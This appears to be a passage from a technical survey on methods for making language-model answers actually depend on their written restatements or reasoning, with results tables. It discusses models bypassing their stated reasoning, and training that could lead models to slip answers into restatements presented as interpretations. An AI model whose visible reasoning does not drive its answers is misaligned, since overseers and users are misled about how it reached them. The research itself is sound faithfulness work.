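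Decide-Then-Answer returned every reading more often than a system that gives a single answer, by 28.9 percentage points on the ambiguous Ambrosia questions and 63.1 points on the open requests. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a single answer to an open request cannot contain both readings. The gain over one prompt that asks for every reading was 13 to 14 points on both datasets. These results show how often the right answers appeared, but Xu and colleagues did not replace a rewrite to see whether the answer followed it.

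One study also tested how to handle a request after the user has picked a reading. Many products rewrite the request to include the choice. Leaving the request unchanged and adding the choice as one sentence produced correct readings more often, by 8.5 points over one kind of rewrite and 10.5 points over another. Losing the user's choice explained only 12% of the failures that rewriting caused. More often, the rewrite left out a formula, an output column or a join between tables.

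The approach that still lets the model answer directly from the original request gave more correct answers than rewriting the request. A model may treat its own restatement as less binding than a user's choice of interpretation. A developer could reduce that difference by adding the restatement to the user's request and sending both in a new call.

Another option is to replace only the ambiguous phrase and keep the rest of the request word for word. This is difficult for models. When Xu and colleagues had a model write versions of a request that were supposed to differ in one choice, it preserved the shared requirements in only 32 of 60 drafts, compared with 52 when it worked from a plan that listed what had to stay the same.

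### Hiding the question inside the model

A model can also learn to write reasoning that contains what the answer needs. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer from its written reasoning with the question removed. Its accuracy averaged about 3 to 4 points lower than that of a version that could also see the question. Corrupting the reasoning lowered the probability of its answers more than it did for the other version, so it relied more on the text.

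A restatement should not include intermediate results, although reasoning can. *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) warns that training a model to answer from its reasoning alone may produce text that simply reveals the answer. If a developer trained restatements this way, the model might put more and more of the solution into them, and a user would then be approving a result presented as an interpretation.

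CASE, a method from Wang and colleagues, keeps the question in the context but blocks the model from using it directly while writing the answer. Language models draw on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and CASE sets the attention from answer tokens to question tokens to zero. The answer can still draw on the reasoning, including the activations the model computed for it while the question was visible. Deleting the question would force the model to recompute those activations without the question. Wang and colleagues report that masking the question this way gives better accuracy and faithfulness than deleting it.

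Those activations could also let the answer depend on the restatement without following its meaning. Suppose a model leans towards using daily prices but restates the request as dividing the averages. The activations at the words of the restatement may still carry the leaning, because the model computed them with the film request in its context. The answer could then follow that leaning instead of the restated interpretation. Wang and colleagues allow for this by also editing the visible reasoning to check whether the answer changes.

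CASE combines the mask with training. Some training examples pair the original question with different reasoning and the answer that reasoning implies. Others keep the reasoning and answer but add a misleading hint to the question or remove the question. Across three models and four benchmarks, faithfulness was on average 37% higher, in relative terms, than with the strongest competing methods, and accuracy stayed competitive. Two of the main measures truncate the reasoning or replace it with dots, so they don't test whether the answer changes to a known target. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most closed models.

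An earlier paper, *Making Reasoning Matter*, trained one model to write the reasoning and another to answer. As Wang and colleagues point out, the answering model could still read the question, so separating the models did not stop it from answering directly from the question.

### Letting a program work out the answer

When a program computes the answer from the written step, the question can't affect the computation. Somov and colleagues gave eight models such a program for each of four tasks. In the grading task, for example, the model fills in a checklist and then passes a list of true and false values to a function that returns the grade. After an edit to the written step, the researchers checked whether the model passed on the edited values.

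With the tool, the gap between F_ID and F_Strong fell below 0.03 in most cases, and in fact-checking it was at most 0.03 for every model. The gap was still large for small models on the grading checklist (0.26 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon 3 3B). The paper gives two figures for some of the gaps without the tool (0.63 and 0.41 for Qwen3-8B on fact-checking), so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. A small gap can also result from a low F_ID, as it did on the table task without the tool.

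Somov and colleagues conclude that much of the original gap arose because models had difficulty working out the answer, not because they ignored the written step. For program traces, they draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of result. They argue that having to pass on the trace stopped capable models from bypassing it.

The tool can't distinguish these explanations because it both takes over the calculation and prevents the model from giving an answer that it reached some other way. Either change would shrink the gap. Better evidence for bypass on the traces is that larger Qwen models followed edits less often than some smaller models from other families, although they were presumably better at the calculation. A competence control that shows the model only the edited trace and asks for the output would settle the matter.

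Copying a checklist into a function call is also a different task from basing a grade on it. Copying the edited values doesn't show that a model's earlier grades came from the checklist. The tool does make grades depend on the checklist from then on, which may be enough for a developer.

Enforcement with the tool lowered average accuracy from 0.49 to 0.28 on the table task, from 0.59 to 0.50 on fact-checking and from 0.40 to 0.30 on program traces. Accuracy hardly changed on grading (0.28 to 0.29). Some of the drop is expected, because a model that writes a faulty trace can no longer bypass it and get the right output from the code. Badly formed tool calls would also lower accuracy, and the averages don't separate the two causes.

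For the film request, the database already does the arithmetic. The uncertain step is translating the English restatement into SQL, which no fixed rule covers in general. A developer could have the model choose from a list of defined calculations and let a program build the query. Some companies already define measures such as revenue once, in a shared layer that their query tools use. Xu and colleagues note that such a layer covers only the choices its creators foresaw, and usually leaves others open, such as how to handle ties.

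### Telling the model to follow the written step

Somov and colleagues also tried stronger instructions. The standard prompt did not mention that someone might have edited the written step. A more detailed prompt mentioned this and told the model to follow the step if it conflicted with the original input. The strongest prompt told the model to treat the step as the ultimate truth, even if it contradicted common sense.

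The strongest instruction raised F_Strong on grading from 0.52 to 0.63 for Qwen3-8B but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 for Llama 3.1 8B. On program traces, Qwen3-8B's score stayed at 0.30 under every instruction. The researchers describe the overall effect as limited and inconsistent, but their fact-checking results include some large gains.

| Model | F_Strong, standard | F_Strong, detailed | F_Strong, strongest |
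|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Qwen3-235B's accuracy also fell to zero under the strongest instruction. There were only two possible verdicts, so the zero is probably due to replies that did not fit the required format rather than to wrong verdicts every time.

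A model that follows its written step more closely also follows that step's mistakes. Under the strongest instruction, Qwen3-32B's accuracy on unedited fact-checking questions fell from 0.72 to 0.58. An instruction to follow a restatement might lower accuracy less on ambiguous questions, because both readings are reasonable. None of the studies covered here tested this.

### Training on replaced text

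Training can change which answer a model gives when its written step and the question lead to different answers. Somov and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edited step and the rejected one kept the original answer. For the film request, this would mean replacing the restatement with the ratio of averages, then marking $1.50 as the preferred answer and $2.00 as the rejected one.

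| Task (Qwen3-8B) | F_ID before | F_ID after | F_Strong before | F_Strong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Fact-checking | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Checking tables | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Program traces | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Most of the gain on grading may have come from better counting, because agreement with the model's own checklist rose almost in proportion. Before training, 83% of the answers that agreed with that checklist also followed the edited one (0.52 / 0.63), and afterwards 85% did. On program traces, the same ratio rose from 55% to 62%, a small sign that the model relied more on the trace.

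In fact-checking, training raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.92 and agreement from 0.72 to 0.93, but the share of answers that also followed the edit fell slightly. The model may have become better at reaching the verdict directly from the evidence. A developer who checked only whether answers matched the checklist would have concluded that training had fixed the problem.

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, reward a model for changing its answer when its reasoning is broken. Their method is called Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization, though it is also listed as Causal Consistency Regularization. During training, an editor model makes a small change to the reasoning, such as turning a plus sign into a minus. If a checking program confirms that this makes the reasoning invalid, the training loss becomes

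L = L_task − λ · D_KL[ p(Y | X, M) ‖ p(Y | X, M′) ]

L_task is the usual penalty for a wrong answer, M is the original reasoning, and M′ is the edited version. The second term lowers the loss when M and M′ lead to different answers, and λ sets the weight of that term.

On GSM8K, 85.1% of correct answers changed after such an edit, up from 22.4% with ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.5%. On a set of biomedical questions, 86.2% of correct answers stayed the same after rewording that preserved the meaning, up from 65.8%, so the model had not simply become sensitive to any edit.

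The loss rewards any change in the answer, however, not just a change to the one that the edited reasoning implies. A model could learn to recognise broken reasoning and answer something else. For restatements, the result has to be a particular answer, so a better penalty would be

−log P(Y = C(m\*) | X, m\*)

This is small only when the model gives the target answer C(m\*) after the replaced restatement m\*. It resembles the penalty that CASE applies to examples with different reasoning. A replaced restatement would also fail the check that Akter and colleagues use, because it is still a valid reading of the question.

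Ambiguous questions are well suited to training with target answers. A developer can include the same question twice, once with restatement A and its answer and once with restatement B and its answer. A model that ignores the restatement can't predict both answers. Neither example teaches the model to accept a false statement. Xu and colleagues' request sets already contain a reference query for each reading, which could supply the target answers.

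*Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) presents a training method that aims to make a model's reasoning describe its behaviour better. The method rewards reasoning that lets a second model predict the first model's answers to altered questions, and it improved the detection of misleading cues by 35 percentage points. Applied to restatements, it could make them more accurate without making the answer depend on them.

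### Rewarding only the answers

In their later work, *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata left the question in view and rewarded only the answers, not the interpretations listed with them. For an ambiguous question, the reward is recall:

R = (1 / |A|) · Σ sim(p, a)

A is the set of correct answers, and the sum runs over the best one-to-one matching of the model's answers p to the correct answers a. For SQL, sim is 1 if two queries return the same result and 0 otherwise. For a question with only one reading, the researchers divide by the number of answers the model gave, which discourages extra readings.

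Suppose the correct answers to the film request are $2.00 and $1.50. The model gets the full reward if it puts $2.00 under daily prices and $1.50 under the ratio. It also gets the full reward if it swaps the two labels or writes "The question is ambiguous" above both answers.

The interpretations could still stay aligned with the answers because, even before training, the model tends to write an answer that fits the text before it. Saparina and Lapata also suggest that writing the pairs in sequence encourages alignment, since each answer comes after its interpretation. A useful interpretation may help the model find an answer it has not yet given, and so earn a higher reward. But the reward does not correct interpretations that become vague or wrong as long as the answers are right. After training, people judged about nine in ten pairs compatible, so any drift was limited, but some interpretations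 were as generic as the one in the film example.

A developer could give each interpretation, without the question, to a separate model and reward the interpretation and its answer only if that model reached the same answer. This would penalise swapped or empty interpretations, but a precise interpretation written to fit a finished answer would still pass. To reward answers for depending on their interpretations, the developer would have to replace interpretations during training.

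This model found every reading for 74.1% of the ambiguous Ambrosia questions, compared with 30.5% for the earlier three-model system. Both systems were trained on Ambrosia, except for the earlier system's SQL model, which often missed the dataset's conventions. The result shows that a system can cover more readings even when nothing stops it from answering directly from the question, without using its interpretations. It doesn't show which system's answers depend more on the interpretations.

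The table compares the main methods. Only the results for rewrites, the added sentence and the answer-only reward concern interpretations of ambiguous questions, and they measure correctness or agreement, not whether the answer depends on the restatement. The other results concern checklists, traces and other written reasoning.

| Method | What it guarantees | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
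| Short rewrite, answered separately | The question affects the answer only through the rewrite | Loses whatever the rewrite omits | Every reading for 18.8% of Ambrosia questions |
| Decide-Then-Answer | The same, if the answering call sees only the rewrite | 2.5 to 3.1 calls per request | Every reading for 63.1% of open requests |
| Attention mask with training (CASE) | Answer tokens can't attend to the question directly | Access to the model's internals | Faithfulness 37% higher in relative terms |
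| Program computes the answer | The answer follows from what the model passes on | Needs a fixed rule; lower accuracy on three of four tasks | Most gaps below 0.03 |
| User's choice added as a sentence | No guarantee | Bypass remains possible | 8.5 to 10.5 points more readings correct than with rewrites |
| Stronger instructions | No guarantee | Can lower accuracy | Fact-checking F_Strong: 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen3-32B, 0.31 to 0.21 for Qwen3-8B |
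| Preference training | No guarantee | Needs training pairs with known targets | Qwen3-8B's F_Strong: 0.52 to 0.73 on grading, 0.31 to 0.29 on fact-checking |
| Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization | No guarantee, and no target answer | About 9% more training time | Answers changed by a broken step: 22.4% to 85.1% |
| Reward for answers only | No guarantee | Needs every correct answer for training | About 90% of pairs judged compatible |
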